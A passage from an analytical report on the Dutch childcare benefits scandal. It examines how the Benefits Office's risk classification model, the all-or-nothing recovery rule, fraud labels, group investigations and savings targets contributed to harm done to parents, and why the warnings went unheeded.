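These applications came from 80,009 people, counting someone twice if the model selected both their rent and their childcare benefit. By January 2024, the compensation agency had recognised 5,439 of them as victims of the scandal. This included 4,451 of the 20,022 people selected for childcare benefit (22 per cent) and 988 of the 59,987 selected for rent benefit (fewer than 2 per cent). The lower share for rent benefit is unsurprising, because the scheme compensates parents over childcare benefit.

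The 5,439 are about one in eight of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the agency kept recognising parents after January 2024 and because the figure excludes people selected in 2013. Even so, the model selected only 20,022 people for childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019, fewer than half the number of recognised victims.

### The study of 2,400 files

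In December 2024 the office published a study of whether handlers were harsher because the model had picked an application, which totals like these cannot show. Its staff went through 2,400 old files, 1,200 picked by the model and 1,200 that had reached handlers in some other way. Half of each group concerned childcare benefit and half rent benefit. The staff looked at every step a handler could take, from the first letter to the handling of an objection.

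For each benefit and each method of selection, the office took 100 files for each of five outcomes: the handler had stopped the benefit, cut it by at least the average amount, cut it by less, left it unchanged or increased it. A sixth set of 100 came from people whom the compensation agency had recognised as victims. The office matched the samples from the model and the other method by year, so that changes in office policy would affect both equally.

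Case handlers from the office who had not worked on the cases the model picked recorded the details. They were told to note what their colleagues had done without judging it. Two outside professors, the social psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, supervised the design and endorsed the report.

The office later conceded that its comparison for rent benefit was unsuitable. It had chosen applications from people whom a handler had recently checked and marked for manual review, so the handler usually already had the necessary papers. Handlers wrote for documents in only 12 of these 600 cases, compared with 423 of the 600 cases the model picked. The office argued that the childcare comparison might work for both benefits, because handlers had treated the model's rent and childcare cases in much the same way.

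For childcare benefit the comparison files came from the High Benefit, High Risk rule.

| Childcare benefit | Selected by the model | Selected by the High Benefit, High Risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Handler wrote for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Reminder after no full reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Phone contact with the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
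| More than one check of the same year | 53 of 600 | 67 of 600 |
| "Treat differently" mark | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Objection or request for revision | 67 of 600 | 81 of 600 |
| Successful objection or request | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |
| Entry in the fraud register within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |

Referrals to a fraud team or another supervision team were rare. The study's text mentions eight among the 2,400 files and its tables add up to eleven, both fewer than one in 200. The office concluded that there was no sign that officials treated the model's cases more harshly, and that where the groups differed, the model's cases had often fared better.

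The phone calls support this less strongly than the study's headline figures suggest. Those figures show contact in 140 of 1,200 files the model picked and 83 of 1,200 comparison files, but they include the rent comparison, which the study had rejected. For childcare benefit alone, the counts were 96 and 77, a difference small enough to be chance.

Parents the model picked got reminders more often than the comparison group, and the gap is too large for chance. It comes entirely from parents whose benefit a handler lowered, raised or left alone. Among those who had not fully answered the letter, 50 of the 76 the model picked got a reminder, compared with 6 of 105 in the comparison group. There was no such gap among parents whose benefit the handler stopped. Of those who had not fully answered, 6 of the 88 the model picked got a reminder, compared with 6 of 53 in the comparison group.

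A reminder may well have decided whether a parent kept the benefit. A parent who got a second letter might have found the missing bank statements and had the benefit left unchanged. But the figures don't prove that reminders worked, because the study groups parents who sent nothing with parents who sent only part of what the handler wanted. Handlers may have mostly reminded parents who had already sent something, and those parents may have been more likely to be entitled to the benefit.

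It is also unclear what counted as a reminder. In the sample, 82 of the 100 stopped files contained a letter but no full reply and no reminder. In the January data, from the office's computer system, only two-thirds of stops followed a letter without a reminder, even counting parents who had replied in full. The difference may be because the system recorded the stop-and-remind letter as a reminder and the people reading the files did not.

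### Marks, objections and victims

The study highlighted the "treat differently" mark as the largest difference between the groups, and the one that went against the parents the model picked. The figures are more informative when broken down by outcome.

| Files with the mark, per 100 | Model | High Benefit, High Risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 91 | 51 |
| Cut by 45% or more | 49 | 24 |
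| Cut by less than 45% | 26 | 20 |
| Benefit unchanged | 3 | 27 |
| Benefit raised | 7 | 20 |
| Recognised victims | 57 | 44 |

When handlers stopped the benefit of someone the model had picked, they marked that person almost automatically. If the sample is representative, close to half of all 26,000 childcare applications must have ended with a mark, because stops were so common. But handlers later asked for fresh evidence in only 7 of the 233 marked childcare cases.

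The best evidence in the study on what handlers thought of the model comes from the applications it selected in which they found nothing to change. They marked only 3 in 100 of these parents to keep an eye on. Officials who trusted the model over the documents should have stayed suspicious of parents whose papers were in order, and the mark gave them an easy way to act on that suspicion. Handlers were much more likely to mark parents picked by the cruder rule, although this may simply be because those parents went on claiming large amounts.

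This counts against automation bias in the strict sense, but it doesn't rule out deference at an earlier stage. Because of the flag, a handler might have demanded more documents or been stricter about what counted as proof, and so cleared fewer people.

One comparison of objections does not fit easily with the study's conclusion. Across all the childcare files, parents picked by the model objected or asked for a revision slightly less often than the others. But among parents whose benefit the handler had stopped, those picked by the model did so in 30 files out of 100 and succeeded in 21, compared with 16 and 10 for those picked by the High Benefit, High Risk rule. This is what one would expect if stops after selection by the model were more often wrong. The tables allow dozens of comparisons, though, and a gap of this size will sometimes turn up by chance, so it is only a reason to look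 further. The conclusion does not discuss the gap, nor does the study discuss the fact that some other process later lowered the benefit in 120 of the model's 600 childcare files, against 80 of the 600 in the comparison group.

In both groups, most parents who challenged a decision succeeded at least partly. About a fifth of the decisions to stop benefits in the model's sample were later changed or reversed, a figure that includes only changes made after a parent objected.

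The sample also shows that a list of victims reveals little about the model. Among parents the model selected, the compensation agency had recognised as victims 35 of the 100 whose benefit a handler stopped, 26 of the 100 whose benefit the handler left unchanged, and 32 of the 100 whose benefit the handler raised. A check that raised a parent's benefit can hardly have made them a victim, except through the delay. Most of these parents must have run into trouble in another year or through another investigation. Some of the 4,451 victims whom the model had selected for childcare benefit were therefore not victims of that selection. The model selected one in eight victims, but the share of the scandal that began with it is smaller.

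### What the comparison could not detect

The study could not compare how often handlers cut or stopped a benefit, the most obvious measure of harsh treatment, because the files were sampled by outcome. If handlers stopped 39 of every 100 applications from the model but only 15 of every 100 from the High Benefit, High Risk rule, the office would still have drawn 100 stopped files from each, and the two samples would look equally severe. Sampling by outcome is a sensible way to get enough files of each kind, and it shows how handlers worked when they reached a given result, but not how readily they reached it. The January data contain the rates for the model but not for the older rule.

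A second problem is that both groups of childcare applications came to the handler with a flag. If handlers had believed every flag, and stopped the benefits of half the honest parents in both groups because they assumed something must be wrong, the study would still have found no difference between the groups. It tested whether a flag from the model led to worse treatment than a flag from a simple rule about large benefits. That is useful to know about the model and close to the test for automation bias, but it is little evidence about deference to flags in general.

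To detect that, the office would have needed applications that nobody considered risky. It could have mixed randomly chosen files in with a handler's other files, without saying which they were, and compared the results. Staff probably did assess some random cases over the years. Those would have made a better comparison group than either of the two in the study, if the records still exist and the handlers did not know the files were random.

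Nobody checked whether the original decisions were right, either. The office explained that the rules and the available information had changed since, so a new judgement might differ from the old one for that reason alone. This makes checking difficult but not impossible. The compensation agency judges old decisions every day for parents who apply to it, and the office could have asked independent lawyers to reassess a few hundred files under the law as it stood at the time. Without such a check, a handler who rang a parent, sent a reminder and then wrongly took away €10,000 would count as lenient.

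The office's own employees read the files, which matters less for simple facts, such as whether a letter went out, than it would for judgements about fairness. But they could presumably tell which group a file belonged to, and they were studying their colleagues' work. The outside professors gave the design some independence. Their comment at the end of Dienst Toeslagen's 2024 study is more cautious than the summary at the front. They wrote that handlers may have been unnecessarily harsh towards all the groups, and advised the office to study what harshness is and what causes it.

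They listed the proportion of correct and incorrect applications a handler sees as one possible cause. If two out of three files end in a cut, month after month, a handler will probably start the next one expecting to find something wrong. The handler would then have learned to distrust parents from the selection of files, without ever seeing a risk score.

### Why a 65 per cent correction rate proves little

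Handlers lowered or stopped roughly 65 per cent of the benefits the model selected, but their corrections are not an independent measure of error. The figure therefore does not by itself show that the model was good at finding errors, as an example with two invented groups of 1,000 applications illustrates.

| | Accurate model, careful handler | Weak model, credulous handler |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a real error | 650 | 200 |
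| Real errors the handler corrects | 650 | 200 |
| Sound applications the handler cuts anyway | 0 of 350 | 450 of 800 |
| **Correction rate** | **65%** | **65%** |

In the first group every parent who loses money has claimed too much. In the second, 450 of the 650 have done nothing wrong, and lose their benefit because the handler assumes that a flagged application must be faulty and treats any gap in the papers as confirmation. In symbols:

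correction rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Here *p* is the share of selected applications with a real error, *s* is the share of those errors that the handler corrects, and *f* is the share of sound applications that the handler cuts. The office knows only the result on the left, which many combinations of *p*, *s* and *f* could produce. For example, the result would also be 65 per cent if half of the selected applications had real errors and handlers corrected nine in ten of those errors but cut two in five of the sound applications.

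An official could reach the same figure without deferring to the flag at all. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 parents have claimed too much and another 450 have a small gap in their payments or paperwork. An official who examines each file independently, then applies the all-or-nothing rule as the office understood it, will also correct 650. The parents suffer just as much as in the second group, but the official has deferred only to the rule. Better training in how to interpret a flag would have saved the 450 parents in the table, but not the 450 here.

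A large share of parents did not answer the letters, which often left the handler with no facts to judge. Finding out how many of those parents were entitled to their money would require reviewing the files again and making a serious attempt to obtain the missing documents.

### Unequal selection and unexplained scores

Critics of the model argue that the harm began earlier, when the model selected cases. Amnesty International argues that by scoring people partly on whether they had Dutch nationality, the office ethnically profiled them, whatever happened afterwards. People with high scores had their payments suspended, had to supply extra evidence, and often got no answer when they asked what was wrong with the evidence they had sent. According to the summary in Dienst Toeslagen's study, the 2024 inquiry criticised the lack of any statistical correction for bias and the spread of unlawfully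 processed data and scores, and concluded that use of the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

People without Dutch nationality made up 4 per cent of recipients but 21 per cent of the childcare checks, so they were roughly six times as likely as everyone else to be checked. If handlers cut or stop the benefit of 63 in every 100 people they check, regardless of nationality, people without Dutch nationality will still lose money through these checks about six times as often. This gap would arise even though handlers were found to treat the model's cases no more harshly than others. Some of it would be justified if people without Dutch nationality really made more errors, but nobody has shown how much.

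Amnesty overstates the immediate effect of being selected by the model, since only new applicants went without any payment. But it is careful to call the model a small but important part of the scandal.

The complaint about unexplained scores has less support in the files. If the missing explanation had been the main problem, handlers should have done better with the High Benefit, High Risk rule, because they knew it flagged parents for receiving a large benefit. Yet they sent those parents fewer reminders, and more often kept a mark on people whose papers were in order. An explanation probably helps only when it gives the handler something to check, such as a rent that keeps changing. Knowing that a family receives a lot of money gives an official a motive to be suspicious but nothing to verify.

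We don't know whether handlers were harder on some of the parents they checked than on others. The people who read the 2,400 files found no references to nationality, criminal records or other sensitive data, and the office concluded that such information had played no part in the decisions. That conclusion goes too far, because handlers knew the names of the parents they wrote to, and few officials would record a prejudice in the file. A breakdown of the outcomes by nationality would have been a better test, because it could have shown selective adherence, in which officials follow a flag more readily when it fits a stereotype. Neither the January data nor the December study contains such a breakdown.

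## How did a flagged case end in a penalty?

The all-or-nothing rule often determined whether a check cost a parent a few hundred euros or many thousands. Under this rule, parents lost the whole year's benefit over a small gap in payments or paperwork. The rule was not in any statute. Dutch law required parents to have a written contract with the childcare provider, and a ministerial regulation listed what the contract had to include, such as the hourly price, the number of hours and the child's date of birth. But the law did not specify what should happen to parents who did not meet these requirements. According to the Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry, the Benefits Office had to work that out itself.

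In December 2009, an employee wrote a memo about parents who were not paying their own share of a childminder's bill. The employee first argued from the dictionary meaning of *tegemoetkoming*, the law's term for the benefit, which means a contribution towards costs. A contribution covers only part of the costs, the employee reasoned, so if the parent pays nothing, the state is paying for everything, which the law does not provide for.

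The second argument was mathematical. Suppose that care costs €20,000 and the state refunds 90 per cent, or €18,000. If the parent pays nothing, the real cost was only €18,000, so the refund should have been €16,200. The parent does not pay the remaining €1,800 either, so the real cost falls to €16,200, and the calculation starts again:

benefit after *n* rounds = €18,000 × 0.9ⁿ

With these invented figures, the benefit drops below €24 after 63 rounds, and the office did not pay amounts that small. The employee concluded that such parents had no right to any benefit.

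The argument fails when the childminder has already received the money. Once the office reclaims €1,800, the parent has paid exactly the required 10 per cent of an €18,000 bill, so there is nothing further to reclaim. The calculation also does not lead to zero for a parent who has paid most of the required share.

The office put its reasoning to the state's lawyer, who replied that unpaid contributions could justify a lower benefit or none, but that the office had to assess each case individually. The lawyer also thought it defensible to set the benefit at zero provisionally, if parents then got a chance to show that they had borne costs. The office set the benefit at zero for everyone who could not prove they had paid their full share. Under a separate article on recovery, people owed the full amount to be reclaimed, and the office took this to mean it could not ask for less. The highest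 administrative court accepted both readings for years.

### A shortfall of €500

Suppose Ellen's childminder charges €20,000 a year. The state pays Ellen €18,000, which she passes on to the childminder, and she has to add the remaining €2,000 herself. She adds only €1,500, so the childminder receives €19,500.

| How the office treats the shortfall | Benefit for the year | Ellen repays |
|---|---|---|
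| All-or-nothing rule | €0 | €18,000 |
| Reclaim the unpaid contribution | €17,500 | €500 |
| Refund 90% of what the childminder received | €17,550 | €450 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, her debt is 36 times the shortfall. Once she has repaid it, she will have paid the childminder's full fees with no help from the state. If the same thing happened three years running, she would owe €54,000.

In December 2012 tax officials proposed a milder option, which was to reclaim only the unpaid contribution from parents who had used the childminding agency De Appelbloesem. The state secretary, Frans Weekers, agreed. Two days later the court upheld the tax office's claim for the full amount. The officials then advised that they had to reclaim everything, and they began doing so in June 2013.

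The rule also applied to mistakes that had nothing to do with payment. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), the inquiry's committee gave examples of errors that led to recovery of the full benefit, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and a contract without the child's address.

The risk classification model checked applications before payment, so a handler's decision to cut a benefit did not always create a debt. A new applicant whom the office refused had nothing to repay, but a parent who asked for an increase in September could have to return everything paid since January. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study for the finance ministry, counts more than 60,000 downward corrections as repayments the office had prevented. This count is too generous, because it assumes the corrections were right. Handlers'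 checks also often affected the benefit for the year before or after, and parents had probably already spent the previous year's money.

### Who could get a payment plan

Anyone who owed the Benefits Office money could repay it in 24 equal monthly instalments, which for Ellen's €18,000 would be €750 a month. If she could not afford this, she could ask for a personal plan based on her means. After two years the tax administration would stop actively collecting the rest, though for three more years it could keep certain refunds and back payments. If she could spare €100 a month, she would pay €2,400 and might never have to pay most of the remaining €15,600.

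People given the label of intent or gross negligence could not use this option. *Onderzoeksrapport Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021), a report by the government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, defines both terms. Intent meant knowingly doing something wrong, or knowingly accepting a considerable chance of it. Gross negligence, which did not have to involve fraud, was carelessness so serious that it bordered on intent, where the person should have understood that the benefit might come out too high.

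Staff usually considered the label only when a parent asked for a personal plan. To keep the workload manageable, the tax administration's collection centre granted plans for smaller debts and assessed the parent's blame only above a threshold. For childcare benefit the main thresholds were:

| Period | Debt | What happened above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 4 February 2016 | €1,500 | Assessment |
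| 5 to 9 February 2016 | €5,000 in one year or €20,000 in total | Assessment |
| 10 to 22 February 2016 | €3,000 in one year | **Label without assessment** |
| 23 February 2016 to 7 November 2019 | €10,000 in one year | Assessment |

On 8 November 2019, staff stopped assessing new requests unless the case involved a prosecution or a final fine for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct.

The collection centre therefore labelled parents automatically for only 13 days. To clear a backlog, its managers decided that staff should presume blame and send the refusal without investigating or giving reasons. About 990 people got the label in that period, about 920 of them without any assessment of their conduct. The Auditdienst Rijk had few documents from the years before 2016, and it found that staff had sometimes labelled debts below the official threshold too.

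An assessment did not always include a serious inquiry into intent. Many assessors were new or temporary staff who knew little about debt collection. In August 2017 the Benefits Office took over the assessments and gave them to its fraud team. The team's instructions, *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), called intent and gross negligence a grey area that needed thorough research, but also told staff not to request any information. If a parent had claimed between 120 and 230 hours a month, a difference of more than 40 hours for at least three months counted as proof of blame. An income that differed from the estimate by €10,000 in a single year also counted.

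As safeguards, the instructions told staff to check whether a parent had moved and might have missed the letters, and whether a parent recorded as not replying had sent some of the documents. But the sample texts for explaining the decision described a parent who had left out some documents as seriously negligent, which the instructions equated with gross negligence. They described a parent who had not paid her own contribution as showing "gross carelessness", which the instructions equated with intent.

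The all-or-nothing rule made this more likely. If the office had reclaimed €450 from Ellen, her debt would have been below every threshold in the table. Officials' reading of the law made it €18,000, 40 times larger and above all the yearly thresholds. Her request for a payment plan would therefore have led to an assessment of her conduct or, in those 13 days, straight to a label.

Parents who asked a debt counsellor to negotiate with all their creditors could be refused through a more automated process. From March 2015, a computer program at the collection centre produced the letter listing the debts, which the counsellor needed. If a debt was above a threshold (€3,000 at first, €10,000 from June) or the file contained a note of fraud, the program added that the person had acted culpably or in bad faith and that the tax administration would not cooperate. Nobody had to look at the case first.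 The tax administration later began examining about 400,000 of these letters, which also covered ordinary tax debts. It is unclear how many contained a refusal. There is no sign that the program used the risk score.

### Labels and fines after selection by the model

The office's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* counts the labels and fines that followed the model's selections from 2014 to 2019.

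| | Childcare benefit | Rent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Applications selected | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Followed by the label | 3,085 (11.8%) | 612 (0.9%) |
| Followed by a fine | 136 (0.5%) | 34 (0.05%) |

Some people appear more than once in these counts. The childcare labels belonged to 2,023 people and the fines to 92. PwC had earlier counted only 2,751 labels for childcare benefit and 599 for rent benefit, and the later analysis does not explain the difference.

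These figures show what happened to parents after the model selected them, but the selection may not have been the cause. A parent could be selected in 2015 over one application and labelled in 2018 over a debt from a different year. PwC could not tell whether the labels belonged to debts that arose from the model's checks. There are also no comparable figures for parents selected in other ways. If 12 per cent of the High Benefit, High Risk cases had also ended in a label, the model would have made no difference at this stage.

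The gap between the two benefits is also weak evidence about the score. The office's file study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, suggests in a footnote that childcare labels were more common because at times debts above a certain amount led directly to the label. Thirteen days and 990 people are too few to explain much of the difference. The size of the debts explains it better. The largest cut to a rent benefit in the data was €4,351, so after February 2016 a rent debt for one year would hardly ever have reached the €10,000 threshold.

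The people who decided on the labels do not appear to have used risk scores. PwC found no sign that the collection centre used them, or that the reason for selecting a parent mattered there. The Auditdienst Rijk examined a sample of people with other marks on their files, including "High Benefit, High Risk". For some, the mark had led to heavier demands for documents, but it had not made a payment plan harder to get. The score could still have contributed at the start, by leading to the check that created a parent's debt.

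Officials imposed about one fine for every 23 labels in the childcare cases. They may have had good reasons not to fine people, but the ratio suggests that they blamed parents far more readily when all they had to do was refuse a payment plan.

### From likely error to suspected fraud

The office said the model was meant to protect people from errors and prevent improper use of benefits, so a high score could mean that someone needed help with a form or was cheating. The model could not distinguish between the two, but in 2013 the government listed it among its measures against organised benefit fraud.

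Staff used the risk scores both to offer help and to look for fraud. In one pilot they mapped the scores to see where a temporary help desk would be most useful. Meanwhile the office's screening team, set up in 2016, was adding scores to its quick scans, short reports on possible organised fraud. A parent with a complicated household and a new job might score highly because such claims often contain mistakes, but in a quick scan that score became part of the case for a fraud investigation.

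PwC went through more than 2,300 documents and interviewed 56 employees to find out where else the scores had gone.

| Use of the scores | People or addresses | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of the 79 quick scans found | Scores of over 9,000 people | Helped to start three group investigations, with no reliable count of benefits stopped |
| A group investigation opened because of the scores | 41 people | 15 lost at least one benefit |
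| Two group investigations that used scores to choose whom to examine | 130 people | In one of them, 12 to 63 people lost at least one benefit |
| Ten joint projects with other agencies | 107 addresses | Benefits changed at 11 |
| Ad hoc requests | Not recorded | Unknown |

In the joint projects, municipalities, benefit agencies and tax officials looked for abuse in particular neighbourhoods. The Benefits Office used risk scores to help choose addresses but did not give the scores to its partners. It put forward 56 of the 107 addresses solely because they had high scores. Benefits changed at 10 per cent of the addresses chosen partly on scores and 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The office usually gave scores to its own staff when they asked, but refused requests from outside.

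PwC concluded that the wider use had not directly led to corrections or stopped benefits, and had only helped to decide which cases to investigate. This is accurate if "directly" means that no score stopped a payment by itself. However, the 15 people in the second row lost a benefit after an investigation that officials had opened because of the scores. The numbers PwC could trace are very small compared with the more than 43,000 recognised victims. But PwC did not search individual employees' mailboxes, and said it could not fully establish how widely the office had shared the scores.

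The same study contains some of the most direct testimony about deference. Several employees told PwC that handlers, who knew that the model's selections had scored highly, asked for documents as instructed and might then have searched them with extra care for something to confirm the high score. The employees were recalling, years later, what colleagues may have done, so their testimony is weak evidence of how often this happened. But it describes a plausible way for a flag to do harm without anyone ignoring the documents. An extra hour spent on Ellen's bank statements could cost her €18,000 under the all-or-nothing rule, rather than the €450 it would have cost her under a proportional reading of the law.

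Handlers first judged for themselves whether a flagged application looked risky, and could let it through if it did not. PwC found a letter or a correction in 76,222 of the 92,882 cases. In the other 18 per cent, handlers left the benefit unchanged without writing to the applicant, although they may have checked other records first.

### Group investigations and the fraud register

Some parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A group investigation began with a report that an agency or another organiser might be helping people defraud the state. The CAF team could then visit the agency. If the suspicion held up, investigators advised the Benefits Office to review the parents' right to benefit, according to Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen's *Aanvullende Analyse CAF/Fraudezaken* (2020). The office then sent an assignment form to one of its own intensive-review teams,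 which wrote a report on each parent.

According to PwC, the CAF team investigated only the agencies and did not review the parents. The Tweede Kamer's inquiry uses "CAF" more broadly, for everyone involved in this way of working. The broader use makes sense for tracing what happened to parents, but it can hide that ordinary Benefits Office staff made the decisions about them.

The group approach encouraged deference more than a monthly list of high scores did, because the assignment form could include a proposal to stop benefits, which a handler might see before reviewing the parent's file. The inquiry also found that officials had added personal data to fraud reports, sometimes including a second nationality. It did not investigate whether anyone meant to discriminate.

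Parents could still be treated as suspects as a group when their debts were collected. In March 2016 the Benefits Office sent the collection centre a list of parents who had used a childcare provider called Twins. Staff were to note in these parents' files that the care was fraudulent, that they should not get a personal plan, and that they should be assessed for intent. The office explained that it had found forged documents, or had strong grounds to suspect them, in most of the cases. That justified looking closely at every parent, but not refusing a plan to those whose papers were genuine. Group instructions could also be lenient. For several years parents from De Appelbloesem could get a personal plan and did not get the label.

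The fraud register (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, FSV) was a tax administration database of suspicions about people. The administration shut it down in February 2020 because it broke data protection law. A case handler who suspected intent could refer a parent to the fraud team, which could then add her to the register. Under the 2017 instructions, staff were also to register anyone they judged to have acted with intent, and the sample text for parents who had not paid their own contribution amounted to a finding of intent. A parent could therefore be registered over an unpaid bill without being fined, prosecuted or asked about her intent.

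An entry in the register could also help trigger the next investigation. In the two group investigations that used risk scores to choose people, officials picked those who met at least two of six criteria. A high risk score and a register entry were two of the criteria, so someone with both qualified without meeting any of the others, such as an odd rent or a suspicious internet address.

PwC found that 1,723 of the model's selections, including 1,208 for childcare benefit, were followed by register entries, but it could not tell whether the selections had caused the entries. In the file study, entries were no more common after selection by the model than in the comparison files, which suggests that the model was not the decisive factor.

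The pattern is similar for recognition as a victim. In the childcare samples that the file study drew by outcome, the compensation agency had recognised 146 of the 500 parents picked by the model as victims, and 145 of the 500 picked by the High Benefit, High Risk rule. These figures exclude the group chosen because they were victims. Because of how the study drew its samples, they do not show that the two methods were equally harmful overall, but a crude rule about large benefits was evidently enough to get parents into the same trouble.

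The model is known to have selected only about one in eight recognised victims, so most of the harm probably came through routes that needed no risk score. It is uncertain how much came from group investigations, partly because the records of several investigations give conflicting numbers of parents. A parent could also face a group investigation one year and an ordinary check the next, and the all-or-nothing rule applied in both.

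## Why did the warnings and checks fail to stop it?

Several years before the Benefits Office had a risk model, it was withholding money on thin suspicion, and staff were deferring to flags that no algorithm had produced. In 2009 they kept a spreadsheet of the citizen service numbers of people whose payments they had blocked. The list was out of date or incomplete, according to a June 2009 project document obtained by the Tweede Kamer's inquiry. Staff had blocked some people on suspicion of fraud and others while waiting for a document. If the document arrived and nobody lifted the block, the family still got nothing, possibly for every year from 2006 to 2009.

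Over the next ten years, employees, consultants, a lawyer inside the office, the National Ombudsman and several judges warned that something was wrong. Most of the warnings reached someone with the power to act on them.

### Work instructions

In August 2009 a team investigating childcare benefit fraud told the office's managers in a memo that it had found many individual cases but few signs of organised fraud. The team also reported unrest among staff about files where they could plainly tell something was wrong but were not allowed to depart from the work instructions. It advised the managers to give these employees somewhere to take their doubts.

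The staff may have been complaining in the memo that they had to pay claims they believed were bogus, rather than that the rules stopped them from sparing honest parents. Their team was looking for fraud, and until 2010 the office put paying on time ahead of checking. The memo is good evidence that instructions outranked a handler's own judgement, but it offers little evidence of what handlers would have done with more freedom.

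The instructions remained binding after the office turned strict. Monique van de Bospoort, who was deputy director, testified that employees had to follow them and were judged on whether they did. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, the office had about 600 permanent and 500 to 600 temporary employees in 2011 for nearly 8 million payments a month. That is roughly 7,000 monthly payments per employee. Gerard Blankestijn, the director, said that staff had very little room for interpretation and that, looking back, it had been almost impossible to do the work well.

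Suppose a handler believes that Ellen, the parent who fell €500 short in the earlier example, is honest and ran out of money in December. Nobody will criticise the handler for following the instruction and setting her benefit at zero. If the handler makes an exception, a supervisor can point out that it breaches the instruction, and the handler can defend it only with a personal impression of Ellen. A temporary employee hoping for a permanent job would have to be quite brave to make that exception.

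Instructions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because handlers did use their own judgement. They let 18 per cent of the model's selections through without writing to anyone or changing the benefit, and they chose whom to mark for future manual review. Following instructions would have protected people if managers had told handlers to telephone every parent before stopping a benefit and had judged them on whether they did.

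In its written answers of April 2024, the inquiry's committee quoted an earlier parliamentary investigation of public agencies, which had found that warnings weakened as they moved up the hierarchy (Tweede Kamer). Staff who would have to carry out a new measure might consider it unworkable, but each layer of management described it a little more favourably. If an agency wrote that it could carry out a measure under certain conditions, the conditions tended to be dropped, and the minister heard only that it could. This finding covers many agencies and mostly concerns new legislation, so it is only indirect evidence about childcare benefit.

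### Political pressure and a target for savings

The cabinet that took office in 2010 planned to save €180 million a year through tougher action on benefit fraud. The figure came from a calculation by the government's economic forecasting bureau, which the Tweede Kamer's inquiry retraced:

(29,180 + 27,000) × €3,200 ≈ €180 million

The first number was the count of recorded fraud cases in social assistance in 2008, the second was the count of breaches of the rules on unemployment, disability and sickness benefits, and €3,200 was an average benefit for three months. In the statistics, fraud included any failure to supply information. Officials at the social affairs ministry doubted that even draconian penalties would raise that much. The minister, Henk Kamp, replied in effect that the amount was in the coalition agreement and he had a duty to deliver it.

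The sum did not include childcare benefit, but the cabinet expected childcare benefit to supply part of the savings. The tax administration estimated that it could recover €10 million a year from childcare benefit fraud. That would have left a gap in the savings, so under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry, officials raised the estimate to €25 million without any new evidence of fraud.

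In the summer of 2013, the Benefits Office and the finance ministry's budget inspectors drew up a "business case" under which stricter checks would pay for themselves. This arrangement came much closer to determining how handlers treated individual files than the earlier target in the national budget had. The scheme cost €33 million a year. The social affairs ministry paid half from the childcare benefit budget and the interior ministry paid half from the rent benefit budget. Both expected to get at least as much back in benefits that the office did not pay out. The Benefits Office received €25 million of the total and used it to set up four extra teams with about 100 full-time posts. These teams mainly handled applications that the risk classification model selected.

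Tax officials found little fraud but still had to recover the cost of their work, so they concentrated on correcting errors in high-risk applications. When a handler stopped a €10,000 benefit, the full amount counted towards the target, whereas finding a parent's papers in order added nothing. The target also discouraged the office from helping people fill in the form correctly, because fewer errors would have lowered the measured return.

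The office's later data allow a rough comparison of the model's selections with the target. Average reductions of €4,488 on 26,054 childcare applications and €896 on 66,828 rent applications come to about €177 million from 2014 to 2019, or a little over €29 million a year. The office counted its returns by its own method and ran other checks, so this comparison is not an audit of the business case. But the amounts are close enough to the target that a marked increase in leniency would have shown up in the accounts.

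In September 2018 the managers saw that they would miss that year's €25 million target. They already wanted to get rid of the target, but thought talks with the two ministries would go better if they had met it. They ordered 2,000 extra checks on High Benefit, High Risk cases. Van de Bospoort told the Tweede Kamer's inquiry that they chose this group because any group of files contains some unjustified claims, and each one in this group was worth more. To get through 1,000 extra cases, the office borrowed staff from the department that handled objections. That December it postponed 1,950 objections from parents by six weeks, into the new year, which meant that any money it had to give back no longer counted against the 2018 results.

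This financing arrangement is the best-documented pressure in the affair, and both the 2020 committee and an earlier advisory committee chaired by Piet Hein Donner called it a perverse incentive. Donner's committee compared it to an official topping up his salary from the fines he imposes, which would be corruption, and said that an organisation financed this way suffers from a moral form of corruption. The evidence concerns managers and teams, and does not show that individual handlers had quotas or that anyone stopped a particular benefit to meet the target. The scheme also cannot explain the blocked payments of 2009, because it was designed in 2013.

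Some officials seem to have needed no financial incentive. The office's enforcement plan for 2012 to 2015 ruled out payment plans for "the fraudster". In 2015 an employee told the newspaper *Algemeen Dagblad* that if such a person won the lottery or inherited money, the office would come to collect at once. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a parent who had used a childcare agency under suspicion, testified that as soon as she gave her number on the telephone, the person she was speaking to knew to show no mercy. She later read notes in her file of conversations between employees and the fraud team, and summarised their message as punishing the parents and setting everything to zero. This is one case, and the summary is her own, but it describes someone treating a mark on a file as proof of guilt when the mark came from a group investigation.

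### Deloitte's warnings of 2016

Most of these warnings concerned parents or the law. Deloitte, the firm that had helped to build the model, raised problems with the selection itself. Sander Koemans, who had managed its team, gave the Tweede Kamer's inquiry a slide presentation from 2016 that listed them:

- The office did not retrain the model regularly, and needed to feed it new cases.
- Staff lacked an understanding of what risk scores were.
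- Responsibility for the quality of the selection left much to be desired.
- Scores were playing a growing part in other work, such as one-off checks, although the model was not up to date.

Handlers' verdicts could change what the model sent them only through retraining. During the months without retraining that Koemans described, handlers who had cleared dozens of separated parents in a row would have kept receiving the same kind of valid applications. They might have concluded that the model was poor or that these parents were good at hiding something.

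The second and fourth warnings are less relevant to the ordinary monthly checks, because most handlers never saw a score. They matter more for the screening team and others who used scores to look for organised fraud. Any of them who took a score of 0.8 to mean an 80 per cent chance of cheating would have been badly mistaken.

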